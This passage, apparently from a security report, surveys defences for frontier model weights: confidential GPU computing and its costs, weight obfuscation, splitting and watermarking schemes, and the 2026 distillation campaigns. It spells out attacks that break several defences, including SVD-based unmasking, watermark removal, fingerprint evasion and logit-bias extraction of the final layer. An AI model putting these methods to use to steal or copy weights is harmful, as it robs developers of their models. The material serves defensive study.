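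Either design should stop software on the host from reading the weights. The difference between them matters if an attacker can probe the connections inside the GPU package, which is presumably much harder than fitting a circuit into a memory slot.

When a large model runs on several GPUs, data also moves between them. NVIDIA left those links unencrypted in Hopper's multi-GPU mode to improve performance. Blackwell can encrypt them, but the operator's software still configures the switches that connect the GPUs. Yin and Wang point out that a customer cannot yet verify that software or the routes it sets. Rubin, the next generation, is supposed to extend the protection to a whole rack of GPUs, according to NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions*. The cloud company CoreWeave expects Rubin servers in the last quarter of 2026 and intends to support confidential computing on them.

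### Which attackers it stops

Confidential computing works best against attackers who have only software access to the host. A cloud administrator can normally copy another party's weights with ordinary debugging tools and little effort. Under confidential computing, the administrator needs physical access or a flaw in the protected software or the chip. The same is true of an intruder who has taken over the hypervisor and of another customer on the same machine.

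The protection does not cover flaws in the program that serves the model, which NVIDIA lists as outside its design, along with attacks that shut the service down. In Brown and colleagues' calculation, a thief reads the weights on an inference server and hides them in answers. With this protection, the thief would have to break into the confidential virtual machine instead of the host, but could then carry on as before, so a developer still needs egress limits. The protection also does not stop customers from collecting answers to train a rival model, because those answers leave the TEE legitimately.

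Many companies manage their servers with Kubernetes, which lets an authorized administrator open a command line in a running program's environment. Schambach and colleagues warn that this also works in a confidential virtual machine, where the administrator has root privileges. Their system adds a second attestation, of the AI program itself, and gives the key only to that program. It also disables the functions that would let an administrator dump the program's memory. They measured no significant slowdown compared with an ordinary confidential virtual machine.

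The threat model excludes side channels, which are indirect clues such as timing. Confidential mode restricts the GPU's precise timers and disables detailed profiling to reduce such leaks, but the defender's engineers then lose tools for finding out why a model is slow.

### How much slower a protected model runs

Measurements of how much encryption reduces a server's output range from almost nothing to more than half. Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, measured the slowdown on the H100 at ETH Zurich. Most of the other results come from companies that sell the technology.

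| Measured by | GPU | Task | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asad and Grunseid | B200 | 229-billion-weight model on four or eight GPUs, answers of 2,048 tokens | 1.5–3.6% |
| | B200 | The same model on eight GPUs, answers of 256 tokens | 14% |
| | B200 | 8-billion-weight model, software without patches for confidential mode | 34–39% |
| | B200 | Training on eight GPUs | 10–13% |
| NVIDIA | B300 | 397-billion-weight model | 1.0–7.5% |
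| Yin and Wang | B300 | Several models, default software settings | 1–28% |
| Chrapek and colleagues | H100 | Language-model inference | 4–8% |
| Schambach and colleagues | H200 | 8-billion-weight model, short prompts and answers | 35–63% |

Asad and Grunseid summarise their results as a loss of 1 to 3 percent for well-configured inference. Their comparisons are careful, as they used the same server and disks in each pair of runs, but that summary applies to services that give fairly long answers. The 14 percent loss also occurred with the settings they recommend.

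The researchers traced the slowdown with a small program that imitates one step of text generation. In each step, the CPU sends the GPU 181 separate instructions. Confidential mode sends them over an encrypted channel, which adds about 12 microseconds to each one, and the step took 2.41 times as long as it did without protection. When the researchers used CUDA graphs, which record a series of instructions and send them as a unit, the step took only 1.04 times as long. This shows that the GPU's arithmetic hardly slows down.

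That explanation is incomplete. At 12 microseconds each, the 181 instructions account for only about 2,200 of the roughly 3,700 microseconds that confidential mode added to the step without graphs. Real serving software also can't always record a whole step in a graph. The widely used program vLLM still sent about 185 instructions per step with graphs switched on, and its throughput fell by a third.

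Yin and Wang found a different bottleneck on the B300. In their main test, small copies of data from the CPU to the GPU accounted for 1.54 of the 1.56 seconds lost. Software normally does other work while such copies run, but in confidential mode the copies have to queue. Turning off the attempted overlap raised throughput from 3,550 to 4,104 tokens per second. An unprotected system reached 4,522, so the loss fell from 21 to 9 percent. These were single runs, so small differences between them mean little. Both teams nevertheless trace the slowdown to traffic between the CPU and GPU, and software changes can remove much of it.

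This also helps explain the high losses that Schambach and colleagues measured. A small model on a fast GPU finishes each step quickly, so a fixed delay takes a large share of the time. Their loss fell from 63 to 35 percent as the number of requests the GPU handled together rose from 1 to 64. A frontier model that serves many customers at once should be nearer the low end of the table. Faster chips may raise the loss again, since the same software lost about 10 percent on an RTX PRO 6000 and 26 percent on the much faster B300.

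Protection costs more for training, because the GPUs constantly exchange encrypted data. If the 10 to 13 percent overhead applied to a training run costing $78 million, the figure RAND cites for GPT-4, protection would cost about $8 million to $10 million. But Asad and Grunseid tested only one server, so their measurement leaves out traffic between the many servers a frontier run needs.

Starting a model can also take much longer. Yin and Wang needed 287 seconds to load a model with 120 billion weights into a protected GPU using the standard loader. They cut this to 8.4 seconds with a loader designed for confidential mode. A developer that relies on starting extra servers when demand rises would need a similar loader.

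A developer can avoid GPUs and run a smaller model inside a CPU's TEE. Chrapek and colleagues did this with Llama 2 models on Intel processors and usually lost less than 10 percent of throughput. The 70-billion-weight version did not fit in the memory attached to one processor, and when it was spread over two, it produced text more slowly than the average person reads.

### Computing without a trusted chip

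Two cryptographic methods would protect the weights even from someone who can open the server and tap its memory. One is homomorphic encryption, in which a computer adds and multiplies encrypted numbers to get the correct answers in encrypted form. The operator could run the whole model without holding a readable weight, and only the key holder could read the output.

Multiparty computation splits each secret number between several computers. If a weight is 7, for example, the developer could give 3 to one company and 4 to another. To multiply the weight by an input of 5, each company multiplies its own part, and the results, 15 and 20, add up to the correct answer, 35. Neither company sees the weight. In practice the parts are random numbers from a very large range, so one part alone reveals nothing. If the input is secret too, the companies have to exchange messages to multiply the two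 secrets, which slows a language model because it performs billions of multiplications for every token. The companies can also recover the secrets if they pool their parts.

Chrapek and colleagues put the overhead of homomorphic encryption at up to 10,000 times, in both computing time and data size. At that rate, an answer that normally takes ten seconds would take 28 hours. They consider multiparty computation similarly impractical, and conclude that trusted execution environments (TEEs) are currently the only workable way to protect language-model inference. They report no measured slowdown for a language model under homomorphic encryption or multiparty computation. Their examples are small image classifiers, which take minutes to run under homomorphic encryption.

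Unlike TEEs, homomorphic encryption also does not show whether the operator has performed the right calculation. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, describe cryptographic proofs that can show this, and checking such a proof usually takes much less computation than repeating the work. But a developer would have to add the proofs to a method that is already far too slow. Even if homomorphic encryption became a hundred times faster, a model at the upper end of Chrapek and colleagues' estimate would still run a hundred times slower than normal.

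## Changing or marking the weights so that a stolen copy is worth less

Egress limits and TEEs protect the systems that hold the weights. A developer can also change the weights themselves, so that a thief who gets past those defenses has a copy that is larger, incomplete or traceable. Most of these changes must preserve the model's answers, which is their main weakness, because an attacker can exploit whatever stays the same.

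### Making the weights harder to compress

A thief who has to smuggle weights through a capped connection will compress them first, and compression works by exploiting patterns. If two rows of a weight matrix (the grid of numbers in one part of a layer) tend to rise and fall together, a compressor can describe one of them partly in terms of the other. Brown and colleagues tried to train such patterns away. They continued training Qwen2.5-1.5B, an open model with 1.5 billion weights, on 100 million tokens, and added a penalty to the usual measure of error:

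R(W) = the sum of C_ij² over all pairs of different rows i and j

Here C_ij is the covariance of the two rows, which measures how closely they vary together. The penalty made the model 3 to 10 percent harder to compress. The effect was noisy, but most consistent at the strongest compression.

If the gain forces a thief to send 3 to 10 percent more data, the 188-day theft in Brown and colleagues' text-only scenario would take 6 to 19 days longer. The extra training is inexpensive, but there is little evidence for even this small gain. Brown and colleagues measured the error in the reconstructed weights but not how well the model worked after a thief had repaired it, and they report no test with a compressor adapted to the new weights.

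### Changing the weights while the model runs

Suppose a model multiplies its input by 3 and then by 4, which multiplies it by 12 overall. The defender can replace the two weights with 1.5 and 8, and no customer will notice, because 1.5 × 8 is also 12. But a thief who copied the 3 before the swap and the 8 after it has a model that multiplies by 24.

Buck Shlegeris, a safety researcher, proposed in 2023 that developers do this to language models. Brown and colleagues describe a version for attention layers, which determine how much each token draws on the others. An attention layer has a query matrix W_Q and a key matrix W_K, and in the simplest case its scores depend on them only through the product W_QᵀW_K. The defender chooses a random invertible matrix O and sets

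W_Q′ = (O⁻¹)ᵀ W_Q and W_K′ = O W_K

O⁻¹ and O cancel in the product, so W_Q′ᵀW_K′ = W_QᵀW_K. At fixed intervals, the defender picks a new O, wipes the GPU's memory and loads the new weights. If the interval is ten minutes, a 188-day theft spans about 27,000 versions of the weights, and pieces from different versions don't work together.

The product, however, is the same in every version, so the thief can use it as a fixed reference. In the example with single numbers, a thief on the server can multiply the two current weights and send out the 12. With matrices, the thief can compute the product's singular value decomposition, a standard way of splitting a matrix into two rotations and a list of scaling factors. This decomposition stays essentially the same however often O changes, so the thief can use it to align pieces from different versions.

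Brown and colleagues' alignment still leaves some trace of O in the weights, so their attacker also has to learn a correction for each layer. They tested this by aligning one layer of Qwen2.5-1.5B, inserting it into the smaller Qwen2.5-0.5B and training only the correcting rotations. Performance recovered within tens of training steps. Relearning every layer of the full model at once was much harder, which suggests that a thief would do better to work layer by layer. They did not carry out that attack on a whole model, so the total effort it would take is unknown. It may be less than their experiment implies, because any two matrices with the right product give the same scores, just as 2 × 6 equals 3 × 4. A thief could compute one such pair on the server and send that.

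The defence therefore requires more skill from the thief, who must also do some computing on the compromised machine that the defender might notice. But Brown and colleagues conclude that the defence isn't enough on its own. They also tried adding noise to the weights, which raised the error of the thief's decomposition by nearly 50 percent and lowered the model's score on the MMLU exam by 6 percent, but they expect a capable attacker to filter out such noise.

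### Splitting the model among many machines

The thief can compute the product only on a machine that holds both matrices. In *Unextractable Protocol Models*, Long, Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues (2026) divide the model so that no machine holds both. They consider volunteers who train and run one large model together over the internet. The volunteers want to earn money from the model, which they can't do if any of them can take a full copy. Each volunteer holds one stage, a block of consecutive layers, and passes its results to the volunteer with the next stage.

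Splitting the model among participants is not enough, because someone can leave and rejoin under new names until they have seen every stage. To counter this, one participant generates a random matrix T at regular intervals and sends it to the participant holding the next stage. The first multiplies T into the weights at the end of its stage, the second multiplies T⁻¹ into the weights at the start of its own, and both delete T. The full model still computes the same answers, but stages collected at different times no longer work together.

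If an attacker has a 1 percent chance of landing on any given stage in each interval, and the model has 16 stages, then without the defence they will probably have seen every stage after a few hundred intervals. With the defence, they have to collect all 16 within about three intervals. By Long and colleagues' formula, the chance of that is roughly 0.03¹⁶ per interval, or about 1 in 2 × 10¹⁸ over a year with a new T every 30 seconds. The formula assumes that the network assigns stages at random and that the attacker controls few of the machines. An attacker with a large share of the machines could hold every stage at once.

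The measured overhead is low. On Llama 3.2 1B, 10,000 changes to the weights had almost no effect on the model's predictions, provided each machine kept a high-precision copy of its weights and derived the working copy from it. Without the high-precision copy, rounding errors accumulated until the 16-bit versions were unusable. Changing the weights every 30 seconds added about 3 percent to response time, 0.1 percent to network traffic and 10 percent to GPU memory. Three sizes of GPT-2 trained with the defence ended with practically the same error as without it, and training took 1.6 percent longer. Long and colleagues simulated these tests on single machines, so a real network could be slower.

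A thief might steal a complete set of mismatched stages. In tests, the model assembled from them predicted text about as badly as one with random weights, and retraining it to a fixed standard took at least 60 percent of the computation needed to reach that standard from scratch. This is one of the few defences for which the added work for an attacker has been measured, and the amount is large. However, the experiment used a model with one billion weights and treated every layer as a separate stage. If a stage holds many layers, the thief starts with larger intact blocks and may need less retraining.

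An attacker can repair the model with almost no work if the same input passes through it at two different times. By recording the data that crosses a boundary on both occasions, the attacker can solve for the combined effect of all the changes in between. Long and colleagues argue that forcing identical inputs is impractical and easy to prevent. But a customer of a public service can normally send the same prompt twice, so the protection depends heavily on preventing identical inputs. Long and colleagues also note the disadvantage that nobody can inspect or disable such a model's weights, even if the model runs a harmful service.

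### Scattering the weights in memory

*CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) leaves the values of the weights unchanged but scrambles where they are stored. The attacker it considers cannot get into the software that runs the model but can read raw bytes from outside it. This might be someone on another machine in the data centre, with a GPU on the same internal network, or with a probe on PCIe, the connection between the CPU and the GPU. Such an attacker has no record of which bytes belong to which part of the model, but normally hardly needs one, because serving software stores the layers in order, in long unbroken runs.

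CloakLM disrupts that order in three tiers:

- It fills idle capacity on the PCIe link with harmless traffic, which leaves less room for a thief's copying and makes the real transfers harder to pick out.
- It loads the layers in random order, so the sequence of transfers no longer reveals the structure of the model.
- It scatters the weights across the GPU's physical memory in pages of 2 megabytes, and can reshuffle them while the model runs. The serving program still finds everything through the GPU's address tables.

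Jain and colleagues tried two known attacks. In the first, they copied the GPU's memory and tried different orders of the pieces until the model gave a known correct answer. Against ordinary serving software, they reconstructed up to 11 gigabytes of weights in about eight hours. With CloakLM, they could not reconstruct even 64 megabytes in the same time, because its 32 memory pages can be arranged in about 3 × 10³⁵ orders. The second attack intercepts data on the PCIe link. They did not have the necessary probe, so they emulated the attack in software on a small two-class classifier. CloakLM reduced the stolen copy's accuracy from about 90 percent to about 50 percent, the same as guessing. The extra PCIe traffic gave less protection. It raised the time to copy 48 gigabytes from 45 seconds to just over eight minutes, which gives an incident team little chance to react.

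The defense adds little overhead. It did not measurably slow answers on models with 8 to 30 billion weights. Loading took 9 to 36 seconds longer, and each reshuffle took 1.5 to 3 seconds. Throughput stayed stable as long as reshuffles were at least 1,500 processing steps apart.

Both attacks relied on memory being in order, so their failure shows only that CloakLM removes that order. Each page still holds about a million 16-bit weights in their original sequence. An attacker who knew about the defence could compare the pages' contents instead of trying orders at random, especially if the model was a fine-tuned version of a public one. Jain and colleagues aim for "cost imposition, not secrecy" and say the defence succeeds if reconstruction costs more than training an equivalent model. An eight-hour search that ignores the pages' contents can't show whether reconstruction would cost that much.

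CloakLM also doesn't protect against an intruder who controls the server's operating system, hypervisor or firmware, because that person can read the address tables. The thief in Brown and colleagues' calculation, who reads the weights on the inference server, has much the same access.

### Keeping only part of the model in a protected chip

On a phone or laptop, the thief may be the device's owner. The processor's TEE is too small and slow to run a whole language model, and the GPU usually has no confidential mode, so designers have looked for the smallest part of a model worth protecting.

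Early schemes chose which layers to protect. DarkneTZ estimates how sensitive each layer is and runs the most sensitive ones inside the TEE, according to *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks and defences for AI on mobile devices. Other schemes protect only the first, middle or last layers. *Amulet* (2025) notes that they gain speed by weakening security, since the device's owner can read everything outside the TEE. *TensorShield* (2025) chooses individual blocks of weights to protect and aims to leave an attacker no better off than someone who sees only the model's answers. TEESlice has the same aim but divides the model before training, according to *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (2026). It confines the sensitive weights to small slices that fit inside the TEE, so it doesn't have to find them in a finished model. The owner can still distil the model even if a scheme of this kind works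 perfectly.

Another group of schemes disguises nearly all the weights and gives them to the GPU, which does the heavy multiplication. The TEE then corrects the result. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*, explain why the disguise can't be very thorough. Adding an independent random number to every weight would hide the weights well, but removing the effect would take the TEE as much work as the original multiplication. Practical schemes use disguises that take little computation to undo, and each leaves something about the weights visible. A column of weights can be pictured as an arrow with a length and a direction.

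| Disguise | Schemes that use it | What the GPU's owner can still see |
|---|---|---|
| Reorder the columns | TransLinkGuard | Every column, in the wrong place |
| Rescale each column | Soter, TSQP | The direction of every column |
| Alter a few of the weights | NNSplitter | Nearly all the weights |
| Add a mask built from a few shared directions | LoRO | Each column's components outside those directions |

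What remains visible is valuable because companies often build such models by fine-tuning a public one, which changes most directions only slightly. The public weights then serve as the attacker's fixed reference. In *Game of Arrows* (2025), Wang and colleagues matched disguised columns to public ones by direction, recovered their order and used some queries to work out their lengths. They then proposed a stronger disguise, ArrowCloak, which turns each column w_i into

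p_i w_i + q_i v

before shuffling the columns. The numbers p_i and q_i differ from column to column, but the mask v is the same for all of them. Adding v changes the directions, and the matching attack then did little better than an attacker who sees only answers.

*Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (Liu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) broke ArrowCloak within about a year by exploiting the shared mask. Every column contains some multiple of v, so v is the strongest common direction in the disguised matrix, and a singular value decomposition finds it. The attacker then removes the component along v from both the disguised and the public weights. What remains of each disguised column again points in a similar direction to its public counterpart, so the attacker can match the columns, estimate p_i and q_i, and subtract the mask. The attack needs no queries or training data. In all six tests,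 it found the right place for at least 99.92 percent of columns. The reconstructed classifiers gave the same answer as the originals on 94 to 99.5 percent of inputs.

ArrowCloak's security argument was based on learning with errors, a hard mathematical problem that underlies many modern encryption schemes. Wang and colleagues had shown that undoing the disguise can be written as that problem. Liu and colleagues point out that a proof must show the reverse, that anyone who could undo the disguise could also solve learning with errors.

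A mask with more shared directions resists the attack better. In tests on BERT, an older language model, using a standard task of judging whether a sentence is positive or negative, the stolen copy agreed with the original 95.5 percent of the time when the mask had 64 directions and 48 percent when it had 512. Liu and colleagues stress that the attack still placed 99.98 percent of the columns correctly at 512 directions. But with two possible answers, 48 percent agreement is no better than chance, so that copy is useless. The larger mask is impractical because the TEE would do less work if it ran those layers itself. For one row of input, each of BERT's 768-by-768 matrices needs about 590,000 multiplications, while undoing a mask with 512 directions needs about 786,000. Undoing a mask with 64 directions takes only a sixth of the work of running the layer, but a mask that small doesn't prevent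 the theft.

Zhou and colleagues found that combining the disguises that need little computation doesn't help much. They proved that any mixture of the four in the table, however long, simplifies to one standard form, and they designed an attack on that form called Collapse. Several schemes change the disguise regularly so that an attacker cannot build up observations of a single one. Collapse exploits those changes, using four differently disguised copies of the same weights to separate the masks from the underlying weights. The attacker then uses the public model to put the columns in order and fine-tunes the result on at most 1 percent as many examples as the original training set contained. Zhou and colleagues report that this yields accurate copies of models protected by ArrowCloak, TSQP and LoRO.

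They also propose two disguises that mix columns and rows, which on average reduced the stolen copy to the level of one made from the model's answers alone. They tested these only against the existing version of Collapse, and do not claim that the disguises would survive an attack designed for them. ArrowCloak looked equally good when it had been tested only against existing attacks. Both new attacks need a public version of the model, so they don't directly apply to a model whose developer trained it from scratch and never published a base version. The largest model Zhou and colleagues tested had 1.5 billion weights.

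### Proving where a copy came from

A forensic watermark lets the developer show that a model found elsewhere is its own. If every copy carries a different mark, the developer can also learn which server the thief took it from and when. That helps to close the leak and supports a lawsuit. The watermark doesn't prevent theft or make the copy less useful to the thief. It may deter a company that wants to sell the stolen model openly, but would do little to deter a government that runs it in secret, where the developer can't examine it.

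Brown and colleagues consider watermarking the most promising of the three changes to weights that they tried. They encode a 128-bit message giving the time and place of a copy, and add 64 check bits for correcting errors. They spread each bit over many randomly chosen weights in one layer as small increases and decreases. Someone who knows the chosen weights and the pattern of pluses and minuses can add up the changes to read each bit, even if many of the weights have shifted. They adjust the changes so that, to a first approximation, the model's error on a sample of ordinary text stays the same. Marking a layer takes 0.1 seconds on one GPU.

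After fine-tuning on 1.2 million tokens, fewer than 3 percent of the raw bits were wrong, and Brown and colleagues report that the decoder recovered the whole message. The 3 percent figure alone doesn't guarantee that, because a code with 64 check bits in a 511-bit block can correct about seven errors, and 3 percent of 511 is about 15. Either the actual error rate was lower, or the decoder used the known padding that fills most of the block.

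The fine-tuning was also very mild. Repairing the small model after compression took more than 800 times as many tokens, and Brown and colleagues do not report whether the watermark survives that repair. They also did not test any deliberate attempt to remove the watermark.

Several ways of removing such a mark take little effort. A thief can reorder a model's internal units, or rescale them much as one can replace 3 × 4 with 1.5 × 8, without changing the model's answers. The marked weights are then no longer where the developer looks for them. *Invariant-based Robust Weights Watermark for Large Language Models* (2025) cites earlier work that defeated watermarks this way and, as its title indicates, uses quantities that such changes don't affect. A developer who still has the original weights might also be able to undo the reordering by comparing them with the stolen copy. If the mark always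 occupies the same weights, as Brown and colleagues describe, a thief with two copies marked at different times can subtract one from the other to find those weights, then scramble them.

Reading a mark in the weights also requires access to the file. If the thief only offers the model as an online service, the developer needs a fingerprint that shows in its answers, such as a secret question that only the marked model answers in a certain way. *Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026) reports that its fingerprints survived quantisation and, in most of the models tested, fine-tuning on two public datasets. *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, says that continued fine-tuning has long been the main test in this field. It also calls for tests against pruning (deleting some of the weights) and against manipulation of the questions and answers.

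Those tests mostly imitate what a thief might do anyway. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (2025) instead assumes a thief who is trying to avoid identification, has the weights, knows how the fingerprinting method works and serves the model to the public. The thief succeeds if the developer's secret questions fail to produce the expected sign while ordinary customers remain satisfied. Fingerprints that consist of a statistical preference for certain word sequences proved vulnerable because the preference also shows up in answers to ordinary questions. The thief can learn it from common word sequences and suppress it. The developer then has no proof that the model is stolen, because the check fails just as it would on a model that someone else trained honestly.

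## Limiting what a model's answers give away

A customer who sends questions to a model can't see its weights, but every answer depends on them and carries some information about them. Egress limits and encryption don't stop a customer from using that information to copy the model. Parameter extraction recovers exact weights, while distillation only imitates the model's abilities. Answers can also leak training data by repeating passages of it.

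### Recovering the last layer from its scores

In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) describe how they extracted exact weights from commercial language models through the public interface, which they say nobody had done before.

Before a language model picks a token, it condenses the prompt into a list of h numbers called the hidden state. The final layer multiplies this list by a matrix W, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary, to give each token a score. The model then converts the scores into probabilities. Because h is much smaller than the vocabulary (8,192 compared with 32,000 tokens in the largest LLaMA model), the scores can't vary freely, and the attack exploits this.

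Suppose a model has a vocabulary of five words and a width of 2. A customer sends three prompts and sees only the last three columns of this table.

| Word | Row of W (secret) | Prompt A, hidden state (3, 1) | Prompt B, hidden state (1, 2) | Prompt C, hidden state (5, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | (1, 0) | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| dog | (0, 1) | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| fish | (1, 1) | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| bird | (1, −1) | 2 | −1 | 5 |
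| tree | (2, 1) | 7 | 4 | 10 |

For every word, the score under C is twice the score under A minus the score under B. Any further prompt would also give a mixture of A and B, because the hidden state has only two numbers to vary. An attacker who notices this knows that h = 2.

Columns A and B also give the attacker a copy of the final layer in different coordinates. In that copy, the row for "fish", (4, 3), is the sum of the rows for "cat", (3, 1), and "dog", (1, 2). The secret row for "fish" is likewise the sum of the secret rows for "cat" and "dog". In general, the attacker obtains W × G, where G is an unknown h × h matrix. The attacker can't work out G from the answers, because changes to the earlier layers could offset any change in G and leave the answers the same.

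Real scores contain rounding errors, so Carlini and colleagues used a singular value decomposition and looked for the point where the scaling factors suddenly drop. This gave the width to within one on five of six open models. On GPT-2 Small it gave 757 instead of 768, and the researchers found that the model uses only 757 of its dimensions.

Commercial interfaces didn't return the full list of scores. OpenAI's returned the log-probabilities of the five most likely tokens, but it also let customers raise or lower the scores of up to 300 tokens through a setting called logit bias. An attacker could use this setting to push four chosen tokens into the top five and compare each with a fixed reference token. Each query gives four scores, so one full list for a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens needs 25,000 queries. Copying the layer needs at least h such lists.

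| OpenAI model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of copying the layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI gave permission for the attack and confirmed the widths. Even for the most expensive model, the number of queries was a bigger obstacle than the price. Copying its layer would take up to 400 million queries, or 46 days at 100 queries a second, and a provider would almost certainly notice that much traffic from one customer.

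The attack also recovers only a small part of the model. In the largest LLaMA model, the final layer holds about 262 million of 65 billion weights, or 0.4 percent. Carlini and colleagues see no obvious way to extend the attack to other layers. Nobody can run a model from its last layer alone, though knowing the model's width helps a competitor guess its total size, which developers often keep secret.

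### Closing the leak in the scores

After Carlini and colleagues warned them, OpenAI and Google both changed their interfaces so that the attack fails or costs more. A provider can refuse requests that both steer the answer with logit bias and ask for log-probabilities, though customers then lose the ability to do both in a single request. The restriction makes the attack about ten times as expensive, which would raise the $2,000 estimate to $20,000, still a small sum for a rival company.

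Removing logit bias stops all the attacks Carlini and colleagues describe, but some customers use it to force answers into a fixed format. Letting customers block a list of tokens instead would keep part of that function without the leak. Unrestricted control over temperature (how randomly the model picks tokens) and over the number of candidate tokens may also leak information, according to Carlini and colleagues. Adding enough noise to the scores would also prevent the attack, but could make the model less useful. A cap on biased queries per prompt would have to apply to all customers combined, since an attacker can open many accounts, and keeping a record of those queries threatens customers' privacy.

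A developer can instead replace the model's final layer with two, as Carlini and colleagues suggest, adding a nonlinear step between them and making the intermediate list of numbers longer than the vocabulary. This would stop the leak, which exists only because the model's width is smaller than its vocabulary. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the added matrix would hold more than 10 billion weights, and the model would have to use them for every token it writes.

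They also propose a cheaper design that gives the model a false width. The developer adds columns to W and multiplies them by random noise that is weak enough to leave the predictions almost unchanged. This makes GPT-2 Small appear to have a width of 1,024. An attacker who knows about the trick could gradually cancel the noise by repeating each prompt and averaging the results, unless the developer reuses the same noise whenever a prompt recurs.

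### The distillation campaigns disclosed in 2026

Distillation trains one model, the student, on the answers of another, the teacher. It needs only text, so hiding the scores doesn't prevent it. The most useful answers include the reasoning trace, the working that many models write before they reply. *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (2025) cites a project in which a base model fine-tuned on only tens of thousands of traces outperformed OpenAI's o1-preview.

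In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million answers from its Claude models (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*). Its September 2026 report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, described campaigns by seven Chinese labs. The table lists the campaigns for which Anthropic gave a total.

| Lab | Period | Exchanges, more than | What Anthropic says the lab sought |
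|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Disclosed in February | 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, politically safe replies |
| Moonshot | Disclosed in February | 3.4 million | Coding, tool use, control of a computer |
| MiniMax | Disclosed in February | 13 million | Coding and tool use |
| Alibaba | May–July 2026 | 151 million | Reasoning traces on software and other long tasks |
| Moonshot | May–July 2026 | 23 million | Reasoning traces |
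| DeepSeek | 14 days in July 2026 | 12.1 million | Reasoning traces |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July 2026 | 3.4 million | Reasoning traces, help with training |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April 2026 | 400,000 | Training data made from its own users' sessions |

Anthropic had earlier told US lawmakers of 28.8 million exchanges by Alibaba between 22 April and 5 June, according to Lawfare. That period overlaps with the one in the table, so the two counts shouldn't be added.

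Assuming an exchange averages 2,000 tokens and a million tokens cost $10, the 16 million exchanges disclosed in February would cost $320,000 and Alibaba's 151 million about $3 million. Long programming sessions could cost far more, and a copier using stolen account keys would pay less.

OpenAI gave its account in a letter dated 12 February 2026 to a committee of the US House of Representatives. The News quotes its claim that accounts linked to DeepSeek employees reached OpenAI's models through third-party routers that hid where the requests came from. OpenAI also said that DeepSeek staff had written code to collect answers automatically. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* quotes another passage, in which OpenAI said Chinese companies had moved from collecting reasoning to longer pipelines that also generate and clean data.

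Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a campaign of over 100,000 prompts that tried to make Gemini reveal its full reasoning, apparently to reproduce it in languages other than English. Google says its systems recognised the attempt in real time and protected the reasoning. It attributes such attempts to unnamed companies and researchers around the world.

### How far to trust the accusations

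Nearly all of this evidence comes from the companies that say they are the victims. Anthropic says it traced accounts through internet addresses, payment methods and request metadata, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It also says MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release. These details are specific enough to be credible, but outsiders can't check them without the logs. Anthropic has an interest in the conclusion, because it competes with these labs and cites the campaigns as a reason to restrict exports of advanced chips to China.

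In September, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI supported the accusations in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They name six companies and call distillation the core of those companies' development strategy. Some details of the advisory are doubtful. It lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek used between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but R1 came out in early 2025 and GPT-5 only in August of that year. At most, the claim could apply to later versions of R1 and V3. The agencies also say Moonshot took significant data from Claude Fable 5, but the only Fable case in Anthropic's September report involves Zhipu.

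DeepSeek and its parent company didn't immediately respond when Reuters asked about OpenAI's letter, The News reported. The DeepSeek team had answered earlier allegations. In *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) describe those allegations as "later rebutted", citing the team's own article in *Nature* and a news report in the same journal. They also note that the allegations have since resurfaced.

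Other critics question whether the complaint is fair. Computer Weekly notes that many people have accused the same American companies of training on other people's data without permission. Fortune (2026) asks where the line lies between the alleged offence and standard industry practice, since every large developer distils its own models. These objections bear on whether the copying is wrong, but not on whether it happened.

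The counts also don't measure how much a copier learned. Most of Zhipu's exchanges in one ten-day period went into cleaning answers it had already collected, and Alibaba used Claude to help build its own training systems. According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek silently passed some of their customers' requests to Claude and returned Claude's answers as their own. Anthropic says its own research found that a student model can improve considerably from fewer exchanges than the labs collected. None of these accounts compares an accused lab's model with a version trained without Claude's answers, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

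### Telling copiers from customers

Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China. Chinese labs reach it through proxy services, which open accounts with false identities and stolen payment cards, or use keys stolen from real customers. When Anthropic sees signs of abuse, it asks the account holder to prove their identity and bans accounts that don't. Honest customers lose some time and privacy to this check. A ban forces a copier to buy new accounts, but that doesn't seem to be a serious obstacle. After Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts linked to Alibaba, the traffic quickly moved to another pool.

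A copier can also avoid the check by buying transcripts from a service that real customers use. Anthropic says SenseTime did this, and that MiniMax set up its own proxy service through a shell company.

Limits on each account's use are even less effective when the copier has thousands of accounts. Moonshot spread almost 300,000 requests across 5,380 accounts over ten days, which is fewer than six a day per account. Xiaomi's accounts averaged about 13 a day. Any limit low enough to stop these campaigns would be too low for a working programmer. Alibaba's accounts averaged about 860 a day at the peak, so a limit might have slowed that campaign, but it would also have slowed honest customers who run automated programs.

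The more promising approach is to look for patterns across many accounts. One request for a careful data analysis looks harmless, but Anthropic describes variations of the same request arriving tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts. Shared payment methods and synchronised timing are also signs of coordination. The US agencies recommend watching for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance, and comparing records between model providers, cloud companies and resellers.

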